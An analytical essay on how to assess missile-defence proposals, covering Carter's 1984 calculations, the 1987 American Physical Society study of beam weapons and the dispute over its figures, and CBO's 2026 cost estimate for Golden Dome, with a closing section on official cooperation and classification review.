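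A perfect one-megaton x-ray laser would deliver about 300 kilojoules per square centimetre over a spot 200 metres wide at a distance of 10,000 kilometres. Carter estimated that 20 kilojoules per square centimetre would be enough to destroy a booster. He could not say whether anyone would ever build such a laser, but he assumed the best one that physics allows. Even then, the United States would need roughly one laser in orbit for each Soviet missile and would have to launch another whenever the Soviet Union added one, a trade he considered intolerable.

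### The American Physical Society's study

Carter played down the fourth step of the method because the exact state of American research was sometimes secret, and because a phrase like "a millionfold increase" can mislead people who do not know the technology. He also worried that such comparisons would make it seem that an efficient defence required only the right device.

Three years later the American Physical Society centred its assessment on performance gaps. It had convened a panel because scientists disagreed so widely about Reagan's proposal, and it asked for an unclassified report to serve as a technical reference for public debate. The panel studied directed-energy weapons and their supporting technologies. It considered kinetic-energy weapons only where they supported directed-energy weapons, and it left out costs, arms control and the software needed to run a battle.

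The chairmen knew lasers well. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard had shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on laser spectroscopy, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories had invented the carbon dioxide laser, according to Physics Today (1987). Their colleagues came from universities and from military and weapons laboratories, including the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and Sandia. They received classified briefings.

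*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, presented the panel's findings in April 1987. The table lists the main gaps as they first appeared. An excimer laser fires pulses of ultraviolet light from a gas, and a free-electron laser makes light by shaking a beam of electrons with magnets. Duty cycle is the share of time that a machine is running.

| Weapon | Demonstrated | Needed | Gap in powers of ten |
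|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | Over 200 kilowatts | A hundred times the power, with a good beam | At least 2 |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | 100,000 times the power | At least 5 |
| Excimer laser | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules | At least 4 |
| Free-electron laser, at about 1 micrometre | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Peak power of 100,000 to 1 million megawatts | 5 to 6, by division |
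| Neutral particle beam | The necessary current, at low voltage | The same current at a few hundred million volts | 2 in voltage and 2 in duty cycle |
| Electron beam | Guided travel over 95 metres | Travel over more than 1,000 kilometres | 1 in voltage, 2 in pulse length, 3 in average power |
| Nuclear-powered x-ray laser | Laser action | Proof of many physical concepts | No figure |

Hydrogen fluoride lasers were closest to the requirement, but the panel considered them less attractive because their long wavelength spreads the beam. It saw more promise in excimer and free-electron lasers, even though they were further from the requirement.

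Looking at the gap in a single measure can also hide the need to meet several requirements at once. Some particle accelerators had already reached the required several hundred million volts but with a hundredth of the required current, while others had the current but only a hundredth of the voltage. A weapon would need both in the same machine, and the panel stressed that designers must make all such improvements consistent with one another.

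Much of the report was about equipment other than the beam. A missile's exhaust plume is far brighter than the missile, so heat sensors alone cannot aim a very narrow beam at the body. Clouds block ground-based lasers, and the panel calculated that the United States would need five sites with independent weather for at least one to be available 99.7 percent of the time. The Soviet Union could send up half a million or more warheads and decoys. Even if a boost-phase defence stopped 80 percent of its missiles, later layers would face 100,000 objects.

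The panel found too little information to decide whether researchers could close the gaps, so it did not conclude that beam weapons were impossible. It estimated that an informed decision would take a decade or more of intensive research, even in the best circumstances. "We did not say whether it will work because we don't know", Patel told reporters, according to Physics Today.

People drew opposite messages from the panel's findings. The New York Times reported that physicists were doubtful and expected long delays. Petras Avizonis, a panel member from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told the Albuquerque Tribune that no basic science ruled the weapons out. Both accounts fit the findings, but readers can easily mistake Avizonis's point for evidence that the weapons would succeed, when the absence of a physical law against a technology shows only that it might work.

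### The dispute over the arithmetic

Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, both SDI researchers, attacked the report before a group of House Republicans on 19 May 1987. They said it contained errors by factors of 10 to 100, and that every error made defence look harder than it was. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) reproduced their statement with other criticisms. Two days after the hearing, a Heritage Foundation paper by Holmes, *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987), called on the society to withdraw the report.

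Wood and Canavan were right about the chemical laser. The SDI programme had tested one at more than a megawatt, but the panel's summary still gave 200 kilowatts. The mistake, which one panellist described as editorial, began during the government's classification review. Physics Today reported that the correct figure reduced the gap between the laser's power and the requirement from a factor of 100 to 20. Patel accepted the correction but still expected problems in scaling the lasers up.

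The two critics put the gap lower still, at less than ten, though they admitted that no single laser had combined the necessary power, efficiency and beam quality. They also said a 5-megawatt laser with a 4-metre mirror would be very effective against current Soviet missiles. Carter's formula helps explain the disagreement. A hydrogen fluoride laser of this size, firing from 2,000 kilometres, would need about 4 seconds to destroy a missile that failed at 1 kilojoule per square centimetre, but more than 40 seconds to destroy one that could absorb 10. The smaller laser might therefore work against existing missiles but be nearly useless against those the Soviet Union could build in response.

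The largest alleged error concerned excimer lasers. The panel said these lasers would need an average power of one billion watts to burn through missiles. Wood and Canavan put the panel's numbers into one of its formulas and got six million watts, 160 times less. Patel replied that the formula was for damage by x-rays, but conceded that the panel should have said so in the section heading. Correcting the heading did not change the requirement for excimer lasers.

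The critics had a stronger case on the power supply for particle beams, which the panel also put at one billion watts. They calculated that a current of 0.1 amperes at 100 million volts would give a beam of 10 million watts. Allowing 3 watts of electricity for each watt in the beam, they arrived at 30 million watts. The panel had assumed a few hundred million volts, but even 300 million would raise the total only to 90 million watts. Other assumptions would have to account for the remaining factor of about ten. Physics Today attributed most of this dispute to differing assumptions rather than bad physics.

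There was a similar dispute over how much electricity each satellite would need in peacetime. The panel estimated 100 to 700 kilowatts, enough to require a nuclear reactor. Wood and Canavan said that a few kilowatts would normally be enough, because the programme did not plan to put radars on the satellites and the mirrors would need cooling only in battle. Physics Today reported that the panel's estimate and Canavan's differed by about a factor of two, which is hard to reconcile with testimony that Canavan had signed. The magazine was not disinterested either, because the society was a member of its publisher, the American Institute of Physics.

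Wood and Canavan also thought that the panel had exaggerated what Soviet engineers could do in response:

- A protective coating would weigh more than the panel supposed. They said that it had shared out the coating's weight among a missile's stages by their mass instead of their surface area. With six tonnes of coating, an SS-18 could carry only one or two warheads along with its decoys, not five. If they described the panel's method correctly, this was a real mistake, because the weight of a coating depends on the area it covers.
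- Spinning a missile to spread the heat would require a major redesign to protect it for only two or three times as long. Carter had assumed a similar benefit, so the disagreement was mainly about the cost.
- A fast-burning missile would still be vulnerable after its engines stopped. Wood and Canavan said that its bus could not release warheads and decoys below 150 kilometres without helping the defence tell them apart. Particle beams could reach down to about 110 kilometres, which left some 12 seconds to attack the full bus. But Carter thought that precise release was possible between 90 and 110 kilometres, and on his figures there would be almost no time for a particle beam to strike.

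These objections concern the cost of Soviet countermeasures more than the laboratory gaps. They matter to the final judgement because a missile that carries fewer warheads is a smaller threat, even if no laser hits it.

SDI officials argued that progress had already made the study out of date. They reported a free-electron laser working at visible wavelengths and a particle source that ran continuously with 50 percent more current than necessary. The particle source closed part of the gap for particle beams, but the test accelerator reached only 5 million electronvolts, and a weapon would need a few hundred million. The officials called going higher a "modest extrapolation", though the voltage was still too low by a factor of about 100. They did not report the free-electron laser's power, so it is impossible to tell how much closer it had come to the requirement.

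The critics had a better argument about the timetable. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization objected that the report had no detailed analysis to support its estimate of ten years. Avizonis agreed that a single figure for all the technologies was a "tremendous" overgeneralisation, and said the panel had not tried to examine each one in detail. He thought the work might take longer than ten years or much less. But Wood and Canavan called the estimate unsurprising, and Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, said SDI scientists had long expected to need at least ten years for some of the weapons. A decade was therefore a common expectation, but it did not follow from the gaps the panel had measured.

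Holmes called the study "basically good physics", but he also complained that it left out kinetic-energy weapons, which he considered more promising for the 1990s. The SDI programme had shifted its near-term plans towards those weapons while the panel was at work, so the study could not show whether a first deployment would succeed. On 24 April the society's governing council obscured this limit by urging against any early commitment to deploying any part of SDI. A letter in Physics Today complained that such a political statement tended to downgrade a technical report. In his reply, Val Fitch, the society's president, conceded that the statement's timing may have made the report easier to discredit (Fitch 1987).

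Some of the argument was about motives. Wood and Canavan suggested that the panel had checked its calculations less carefully when the results confirmed an intuition that missile defence was hard. This can happen to any assessor, including one who wants a project to succeed. Canavan later disavowed the political charges and told *Physics Today* that there had been "no cabal". Robert Park, who ran the society's Washington office, pointed out in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* that the only technical challenge came from two scientists in the SDI programme. Their employment was a reason to check their claims, but their claim about the chemical laser was true.

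The argument continued into November, when Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel went through ten technical issues in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*. The panel had already conceded by June that it had given the wrong power for chemical lasers and that its heading on x-ray damage was unclear. The first concession weakened its statement that every candidate needed improvements of at least a factor of 100. It did not affect the larger gaps for the lasers the panel preferred, or the finding that nobody knew enough to decide.

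### Breakthroughs and failed predictions

Carter's four common "misapprehensions" about missile defence are a useful test of the gap method, because a single impressive ratio can lead readers into all of them. A laser a hundred times more powerful would close the gap in the table, but its builders would still need to aim the beam, protect the satellites and pay for the fleet. Unlike the Manhattan Project's engineers, they also face an opponent who can raise the requirement, so the gap may grow even while the laser improves.

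Measuring present performance cannot rule out a breakthrough that would suddenly shrink the gap between that performance and the requirement. Carter answered that a new component would not necessarily solve the problems of cost, vulnerability and countermeasures. Bloembergen and colleagues warned that a beam too weak to stop missiles could still destroy the defence's own satellites, which follow known orbits and carry delicate mirrors and sensors.

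Carter also warned against trusting predicted performance too much. Analysts usually quote a system's most likely performance, but a real battle could turn out very differently. Air-defence crews in the Second World War learned over many raids to shoot down several percent of the attacking bombers. A missile defence would have no such practice before its first nuclear war, so a planner could not rely on near-perfect performance even if every component met its specification.

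Weinberger had answered the sceptics with Admiral Leahy's failed prediction about the atomic bomb. He also quoted Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. In 1946 Bush said of intercontinental missiles, "I don't think anybody in the world knows how to do such a thing", and felt confident it would be a long time before anyone did. Weinberger said both men were "proved wrong quickly".

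Leahy would have failed the first step of the gap method. He said he spoke "as an expert in explosives", but an atomic bomb releases nuclear rather than chemical energy, so his experience with ordinary explosives did not cover the properties that mattered. Bush's statement about what people knew in 1946 was reasonable, because nobody could yet build an intercontinental missile. His forecast was much riskier, and the Soviet Union flew such a missile 11 years later, in August 1957.

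A performance gap can support a claim about the present state of knowledge, like Bush's first, but his second also needs evidence of how fast the technology is improving. The panel's estimate of a decade or more lacked that evidence too. But Weinberger's examples cannot show how often a large gap closes, because he chose two sceptics who turned out to be wrong and left out those who were right.

### The Airborne Laser

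The Airborne Laser later narrowed one of the gaps the panel had identified. The Air Force and its contractors built this iodine laser into a Boeing 747 to destroy missiles in their boost phase. In 1987 the panel had found that such lasers produced only 5 kilowatts and needed to improve by at least five powers of ten. The aircraft's laser was in the megawatt class, an improvement of more than two powers of ten. In February 2010 it destroyed a ballistic missile in flight off the coast of California.

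That success showed that a laser can destroy a rising missile and that a large gap in laser power can shrink a great deal. But the aircraft's task was much easier than stopping a mass launch from thousands of kilometres away, and getting that far took 23 years. Robert Gates, the Defense Secretary, had already told Congress in 2009 that the laser would need 20 to 30 times more power to fire from a practical distance. In Carter's formula, that increase in power extends the range only about fivefold, even ignoring the light that the air absorbs. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2011.

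## Assessing an invented design when the real one is withheld

An assessor can use physics to calculate how far a laser falls short of its task, but needs a design to estimate what a whole defence would cost or how many satellites it would need. If the owner withholds the design or has not made one, the assessor can invent a substitute, called a notional system, based on the owner's public aims.

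The inventor of a notional system works out what it would take to meet the stated aim. An analyst making a forecast predicts what the government will build, and one making a reconstruction pieces together the real design from contracts, photographs and test records. A notional system is therefore not wrong just because the government builds something else. It is wrong if it would not meet the aim, if the arithmetic fails, or if a much cheaper design would do the same job.

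### Carter's defence against 1,400 missiles

Carter invented a complete missile defence in his 1984 paper to show how its layers would interact and how big it would be. He did not mean to imply that "anything remotely like it ever could or would be built". He took the goal of nationwide protection literally, so the defence had to be able to engage every Soviet missile, whatever its target. Most of his assumptions favoured the defence.

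The attacker in this example has 1,400 missiles in one large region, each with ten warheads. Every warhead travels with nine light decoys that resemble it in space and one heavier decoy that resembles it during re-entry. That makes 14,000 warheads, 126,000 light decoys and 14,000 heavy ones.

| Layer | What it has to handle | Weapons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical lasers in orbit | 150 missiles launched at once | 160 |
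| X-ray lasers in orbit | 1,400 missiles launched at once | 900 |
| Midcourse interceptors | 1,400 warheads and 12,600 light decoys | 28,000 |
| Terminal interceptors | 140 warheads and 140 heavy decoys | 140,000 |

The chemical lasers deal with small attacks. Because the missiles spin to spread the heat, each laser needs 5 seconds per missile and can destroy 30 in the 150 seconds available. Carter put five lasers at each of 32 orbital positions, for a total of 160 (his summary table lists 180, but his text gives 160 twice). Only one position is over the missile fields at any moment, so its five lasers can stop 150 missiles.

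For a full attack, Carter added the bomb-powered x-ray lasers. He assumed that each laser worked perfectly and could hit 50 missiles, so the defense would need 28 in position at any moment and about 900 in orbit.

He then assumed that a tenth of the missiles would survive. Two bases of midcourse interceptors could cover the whole country, but the Soviet Union might aim everything at one half of it. Each base therefore needed 14,000 interceptors, one for every warhead and decoy.

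The terminal layer is the largest because each of its interceptors protects a small area. Carter assumed that the midcourse layer would stop 90 percent of what reached it, leaving 280 objects. A terminal interceptor covers a radius of about 50 kilometres, so the United States would need more than 1,000 sites. Equipping each site to intercept all 280 objects would take 280,000 interceptors. Carter halved that number in the hope that the attack would be spread more evenly, which left 140,000 interceptors, or 500 for each object expected to reach the terminal layer.

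One assumption about decoys can change these totals a great deal. Carter assumed that the midcourse layer would destroy most of the heavy decoys along with the warheads. That would take more midcourse interceptors than his table lists. If the midcourse layer used its sensors to identify the heavy decoys as harmless and let them pass, the terminal layer would face 1,400 of them instead of 140, and would have to prepare for five and a half times as many objects in total. Better sensors in one layer could therefore make the next layer far more expensive, unless the two layers shared their data on each object.

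Carter said it was impossible to assess how well this defence would perform, since nobody could yet design many of its parts. But the exercise showed that the number of weapons it needed would rise in proportion to the number of Soviet missiles, so if the Soviet Union doubled its force, the United States would have to double its x-ray lasers and interceptors. Carter expected such a race to greatly favour the Soviet side.

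### The price of a thousand more missiles

Carter worked out one such race in detail, using the simpler chemical lasers from his first example, which need 1.7 seconds to destroy a non-spinning missile. He assumed that the Soviet Union would add 1,000 small missiles in one region, at a cost of $10 billion to $20 billion.

1. If the missiles burn for 200 seconds, one laser overhead can destroy about 120 of them.
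2. The defence needs 1,000 ÷ 120, or just over eight, more lasers overhead.
3. For every laser overhead, 32 must be in orbit, so the United States has to add 1,000 × 32 ÷ 120, or about 270 laser stations.

That is one new station for roughly every four new missiles. Carter did not need to know what a station would actually cost to judge the trade, and he didn't know. Dividing the Soviet bill by 270 gives a break-even cost of about $37 million to $74 million to build, launch and maintain each station. He thought the trade looked like "a losing proposition" for the United States even with very successful lasers.

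The result depends heavily on where the missiles are. If the Soviet Union spread them across its existing missile fields, about one laser in 11 would be within range, and the United States would need only about 90 more stations. But assuming 200 seconds favours the defence. With the 150 seconds Carter allowed elsewhere, the number rises from 270 to about 360. The attacker chooses both the location and the burn time, so a cautious planner would have to prepare for the higher figures.

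### Why leakage rates do not simply multiply

Multiplying the leakage rates of each layer is a misleading way to estimate a layered defense's overall performance, and Carter used an example to explain why. If the boost-phase layer lets through 25 percent of an attack, the midcourse layer 15 percent of what reaches it, and the terminal layer 10 percent of what reaches it, multiplying gives an overall leakage of 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.4 percent.

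It treats each percentage as a fixed property of the layer, but a layer that runs out of interceptors starts to let everything through. Suppose 1,000 warheads attack, and the two later layers have only enough interceptors to stop what they would stop if everything went to plan:

| | Boost phase works as planned | Boost phase lets through half |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads reaching the midcourse layer | 250 | 500 |
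| Warheads it stops | 212 | 212 |
| Warheads reaching the terminal layer | 38 | 288 |
| Warheads it stops | 34 | 34 |
| Warheads getting through | 4 | 254 |

If boost-phase leakage doubles to 50 percent, 254 warheads get through this defence, because the first layer's failure overwhelms the other two. Multiplying the layers' leakage rates would give only seven or eight.

Layers can also help one another. Carter noted that a good boost-phase defence might disrupt the timing an attacker relies on to swamp the terminal layer. The number of warheads that get through also does not determine how many targets are destroyed, because the attacker can concentrate on a few targets and the defender can choose which to protect.

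Carter's own design also assumed a percentage, since he sized each layer as if the one before it had stopped 90 percent. He used that figure to estimate how many weapons the defence would need, and did not claim that the defence would achieve it. If the boost-phase layer let through 20 percent instead of 10, the midcourse layer would need twice his 28,000 interceptors.

He also objected to comparing a three-layer defence with a cheaper two-layer one. A $200 billion defence should outperform a $50 billion one, so it is more useful to ask whether the extra $150 billion would achieve more if spent on the two existing layers than on a third.

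### CBO's version of Golden Dome

CBO faced a similar problem with Golden Dome. Its *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), published on 12 May, explained that the Pentagon had not released "what and how many systems will be deployed", which made it impossible to estimate the long-term cost of the Pentagon's system. CBO's analysts instead priced a notional system with capabilities "broadly consistent" with Trump's order, and estimated that it would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years in 2026 dollars. They called this "one illustrative approach rather than an estimate of a specific Administration proposal", as quoted in PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

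The order told CBO which kinds of defence to include, such as interceptors in orbit, but not how many. CBO chose those numbers and described the result as a "middle ground" between smaller and larger systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists its four layers:

| Layer | Size | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 7,800 interceptor satellites | Up to 10 ICBMs launched almost together, and hypersonic glide vehicles |
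| Upper surface | 3 sites with 60 interceptors each | ICBMs |
| Lower surface | 4 sites with 48 interceptors each | ICBMs and hypersonic glide vehicles |
| Regional | 35 sites with radars and shorter-range interceptors | ICBMs, glide vehicles and cruise missiles |

The space layer accounts for about 60 percent of the cost. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's reasoning at length. An interceptor has to orbit low, at about 300 to 500 kilometres, to reach a missile before the boost phase ends. Satellites that low keep moving round the Earth, so CBO's design needed 7,800 in orbit to have 20 always within reach, two for each of ten missiles.

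Carter found the same problem with lasers, but it is worse for interceptors. He needed 32 lasers in orbit for each one over a single region, while CBO's figures imply 390 interceptors in orbit for each one within reach. The ratio is higher for interceptors because they have to fly to their targets, whereas a laser beam covers thousands of kilometres almost instantly.

Air resistance also pulls the satellites down after about five years. CBO expected the layer to need nearly 1,600 replacements a year and roughly 30,000 satellites over two decades. At an average of $22 million each, the satellites make up most of the layer's $723 billion acquisition cost. Operating it would add $20 billion, bringing the total to $743 billion.

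CBO also priced the system without this layer. According to Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026), the cost would drop to $448 billion, but the system would no longer match the order, which specifically called for interceptors in space.

CBO judged that even the full version could fully engage only an attack by a regional adversary such as North Korea, or a small one by Russia or China. DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026) reported CBO's caveat that "'fully engage' is not the same as 'fully defeat'", because no defence works every time. Russia or China could overwhelm the system with their existing nuclear forces, and regional adversaries might respond by building more missiles or better countermeasures.

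CBO was lenient towards the programme in assuming a space layer that can engage only ten missiles at once, although Trump's order named major powers among the attackers. A design that took the order literally, as Carter did with Reagan's goal, would need many more interceptors and would cost more than $1.2 trillion.

### The gap between $185 billion and $1.2 trillion

Trump first said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be finished in about three years. The Pentagon has since raised the figure to $185 billion over roughly the decade to 2035.

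CBO offered two explanations, which could both be true, for why its estimate was so much higher than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon might be planning a more limited system than the notional one, or it might expect other parts of the defence budget to pay for some of it. For example, the armed services could buy interceptors from their ordinary missile accounts. CBO also noted that the Pentagon's figure seems to cover a shorter period.

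The shorter period cannot explain the whole gap. At $22 million each, the first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion, not counting replacements or ground sites. If the $185 billion is meant to cover everything, the Pentagon must be planning far fewer space interceptors than CBO assumed, much cheaper ones, or none.

Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Defense One that the gap "can only mean one thing", that the administration is not building what the order described. His claim is too strong, because money from other accounts could explain part of the difference, but later evidence supports him at least for the first stage. In September 2026 General Guetlein said that stage was meant to deter an attempt to kill the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state. El Cronista called this a much smaller job than the one in the order. The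 second stage, due in 2035, may be more ambitious.

### "Not estimating what we're building"

Guetlein dismissed CBO's report within days. "They're not estimating what we're building," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. He had given lawmakers much the same answer in April, when they asked about Harrison's figures.

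There is a serious argument behind this, though it could still be an evasion. Guetlein said that CBO had taken technology from the early 2000s, designed to protect small areas, and multiplied it to cover a continent. A defence planned for the whole country from the start could have a different layout. It could connect sensors the military already owns, and use AI and modern manufacturing to make each interception cheaper. If a design like that met the order for a fraction of the price, CBO's estimate would be a poor guide to what the country needs to spend.

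The argument is strongest against CBO's regional layer. CBO used existing weapons such as the Patriot and chose 35 sites to give the entire country some protection in the terminal phase. At a Senate hearing on 29 September, reported in MeriTalk's *Sen King*, David Mosher of CBO agreed that concentrating ground-based defences on certain parts of the country would cost less. Thomas Karako, a missile-defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that the military already keeps a list of places to defend first. But protecting selected places would be a narrower goal than the order's.

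It is much weaker against the space layer, which accounts for most of the cost. The United States has no orbital interceptors to copy, and CBO's design needs so many because of the way satellites move, but new technology could make each one cheaper. Guetlein said that CBO's price per interceptor was above his targets and that he was pressing companies for simpler designs. If the companies cut that price by nine-tenths, to $2.2 million, the interceptors would cost roughly $70 billion over 20 years instead of nearly $700 billion. The rest of CBO's system would still cost $448 billion, so cheaper interceptors alone would not bring the total down to $185 billion.

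Outsiders cannot check whether Guetlein has a better design, because the Pentagon has not shared it with them. His stated reasons, in Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate*, were that CBO "didn't come and ask us what we're building" and that his office was keeping details from the public because of the threat from foreign intelligence. CBO declined at the time to say whether it had asked.

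By August, accounts of the programme office's dealings with CBO had diverged. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reported Mosher as saying that the office had refused to meet CBO. A later blog post, Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026), claimed that the office had briefed CBO four months after the estimate came out, but this is weak evidence because neither side has confirmed it.

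Secrecy towards the public is easier to defend than secrecy towards Congress. In September Guetlein said his office was deliberately sharing the architecture with its "stakeholders" and withholding it from adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. At the same conference Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs the Senate subcommittee responsible for missile defence, said Congress needed "better information". She supports Golden Dome and thought CBO's analysis unrealistic, but she attributed the problem to the lack of a clear understanding of the planned defence, according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*.

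A briefing might not have changed CBO's figure. Mosher said in August that some knowledge of the Pentagon's plans would not have changed the estimate for the order, Federal News Network reported. He told the Senate in September that CBO "did not estimate the cost of \[the DOD\] system at all", and Guetlein agrees. Both numbers could be right, because CBO priced the president's stated aim and the Pentagon priced its own plan. Supporters of the programme can't fairly cite that aim as the benefit and the Pentagon's $185 billion as the cost unless they show that the plan meets the aim.

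### Which assumptions drive the other estimates

Harrison has priced a range of designs at $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, and most of the variation comes from the space interceptors. One of his designs costs roughly $1 trillion over two decades, which looks close to CBO's estimate.

| Estimate | Missiles it can engage in boost phase | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Not disclosed | To 2035 | $185 billion |
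| CBO, without space interceptors | None | 20 years | $448 billion |
| Harrison, one design | 5 | 20 years | About $1 trillion |
| CBO, full system | 10 | 20 years | $1.2 trillion |

The two trillion-dollar systems have similar prices but different designs. Harrison's space interceptors can engage half as many missiles in the boost phase as CBO's, but they can also attack 50 hypersonic weapons as they glide and 50 warheads in midcourse. CBO left out space interceptors for the midcourse phase. The estimates support the claim that a system with a substantial space layer would cost far more than $185 billion, but they do not confirm each other's details.

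The American Physical Society's 2025 panel estimated the number of interceptors rather than their cost. It found that stopping ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit, twice CBO's number. A difference this large is unsurprising because, according to CBO's analysts, the total depends mainly on how fast the interceptors fly, how soon they can launch, how many missiles they must engage at once and which latitudes they cover. The total also rises when missiles burn out sooner, because each interceptor has less time to reach them. Solid-fuel missiles generally burn faster than liquid-fuelled ones, so assuming solid-fuel missiles tends to increase the number of interceptors required.

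Launch costs matter much less than they used to. CBO's 2025 figures drew on its own 2004 study and a 2012 study by the National Research Council. According to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025), those studies priced 1,300 interceptors at $264 billion and 2,000 at $831 billion, and assumed launch costs of about $10,000 per pound. That is more than 40 times the $500 per kilogram in CBO's 2026 report. In that report, launches make up less than 5 percent of the space layer's cost, so even free launches would save very little. The total is still high because the new system has four to six times as many interceptors as the earlier designs.

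Harrison thinks that building prototypes cannot solve this problem, because the number of satellites is "a matter of orbital mechanics". He is right that no prototype can keep a satellite in place over North Korea. But tests could show that interceptors cost less than analysts assume, or that they fly faster or launch sooner, which would reduce the number of satellites needed. The system would still need many satellites for each missile. If it grows in proportion to the attack, as CBO's reasoning implies, each extra missile that North Korea can launch at once would require about 780 more satellites.

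### When the real design changes

A sponsor can also change its plans during an assessment, as SDI's managers did when they turned to kinetic-energy weapons while the physicists were studying beam weapons. Carter's notional system was vulnerable to such a change because it used only beam weapons in the boost phase. His count of laser stations would not have helped anyone assess a fleet of orbital interceptors. His ratio between the weapons overhead and the weapons in orbit would have been more useful, since any weapon in low orbit spends most of its time away from its targets.

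Golden Dome may change in the same way, since Guetlein has made the boost-phase interceptors conditional on cost and says the Pentagon has "other options". Meanwhile, the spending continues. He said in August that his office had committed 90 percent of its first $22.5 billion, and in November his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said the programme was still advancing on money already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

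CBO published a $448 billion estimate for a system without space interceptors alongside the full price, so that Congress would already have a figure if the Pentagon dropped them. CBO also warned that such a system would not do what the president ordered.

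## What official cooperation gives an assessor and what it costs

CBO had to invent a version of Golden Dome because the Pentagon would not describe its own. In the 1980s, by contrast, assessors of SDI often received official cooperation, meaning that the owners of the secrets gave them briefings, documents, visits or staff time. Carter, the American Physical Society's panel and the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) all had this help, and they learned things that no outsider could have worked out. In return, the Pentagon gained a good deal of influence over what they could publish and when.

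### What each form of cooperation contributes

Briefings are quick, and they let an assessor ask officials about the gaps in their own knowledge. In August 1984 OTA's analysts sent the CIA seven topics for its study of missile defence, including Soviet beam weapons and likely Soviet responses to SDI. The CIA's *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984), a file of letters and memos, records two sessions of two hours each. At the second, officials described Soviet research on beam weapons and the gaps in American intelligence about it, but ran out of time before reaching Soviet compliance with arms treaties.

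An assessor with documents can regroup the information in them. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), which ran the programme, gave OTA figures for its spending on computing and battle management, about $276 million. SDIO had listed $32.8 million of this under software engineering. OTA's analysts regrouped the projects by the problem each was meant to solve, and found only $2.5 million going to new techniques for writing dependable software. The figures are approximate because the categories overlapped. A briefer from SDIO would have had little reason to group the spending this way.

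Secret documents also need secure storage. The CIA held back three reports in August 1984 until it had approved OTA's facilities. In November OTA asked for six more publications, and a CIA liaison officer warned colleagues that they "should have a respectable rationale" if they refused.

A site visit gives an assessor access to the people doing the work. Carter spent three days at the Livermore laboratory in October 1983, where researchers briefed him on Excalibur, the x-ray laser project.

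Owners can also have their staff check drafts and supply newer information. SDIO's chief scientist attended the advisory panel for OTA's second major study of SDI as an invited observer, and SDIO's staff commented on the final drafts. SDIO's biggest contribution was a specific architecture for the first phase, which let OTA assess what the managers proposed to build. OTA had struggled in 1985 because SDIO had no such architecture to examine.

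Without permission to publish, an assessor may be unable to tell the public anything. Permission usually depends on a classification review, in which the owner checks the text and can remove secret material.

Official cooperation makes the assessor dependent on the owner. The CIA decided OTA's requests case by case, and the liaison officer noted that the agency's analysts were "not anxious to spend more time" on briefings. Congress added to this dependence when the House Armed Services Committee, in requesting the first study, urged OTA to coordinate closely with members of the Fletcher panel, whose work OTA was supposed to examine.

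### Seven months in classification review

The American Physical Society's council authorised its study of beam weapons in November 1983, hoping the panel would see classified information. The following month Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, endorsed an independent study. He thought it could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims", according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. By June 1985 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, and SDIO's director, General James Abrahamson, had also promised to cooperate.

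Government agencies, national laboratories and contractors gave the panel extensive help, as promised. In return for access, the panel agreed to let officials review its report before publication, according to Cohen's Harvard Crimson article *Classified SDI Report Revised for Publication*.

The panel finished a draft in June 1986 and gave it to a separate review committee that the society had set up to advise its council. George Pake, a research executive at Xerox, chaired the committee, which told the panel to bring the text closer to its final form before sending it to the government. The table shows what happened next.

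| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 1986 | The panel submits more than 800 double-spaced pages, which it considers unclassified |
| December | SDIO tells the panel that roughly half is classified. Just before Christmas, the two sides go through the text paragraph by paragraph |
| 15 January 1987 | The panel sends back a revised version |
| End of January | Louis Marquet of SDIO announces that release is probably a couple of weeks away |
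| February and March | Officials at the State, Energy and Defense departments and the three armed services read the text |
| 21 March | Patel, the panel's co-chairman, receives a version with cuts, which the panel and the review committee reject |
| 10 April | After negotiations restore some of the material, SDIO asks for a few last changes and clears the report |
| 23 April | The society releases it |

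The review took almost seven months, less than half of the total delay. The society's council had hoped to publish in autumn 1985, but the panel did not meet until early 1985, and the study itself took a year and a half.

Some of the revision may have helped readers. After the December meeting, panel members often replaced the disputed passages with their own calculations or references to published work. Readers can check these, but they have to trust a claim based on a secret briefing.

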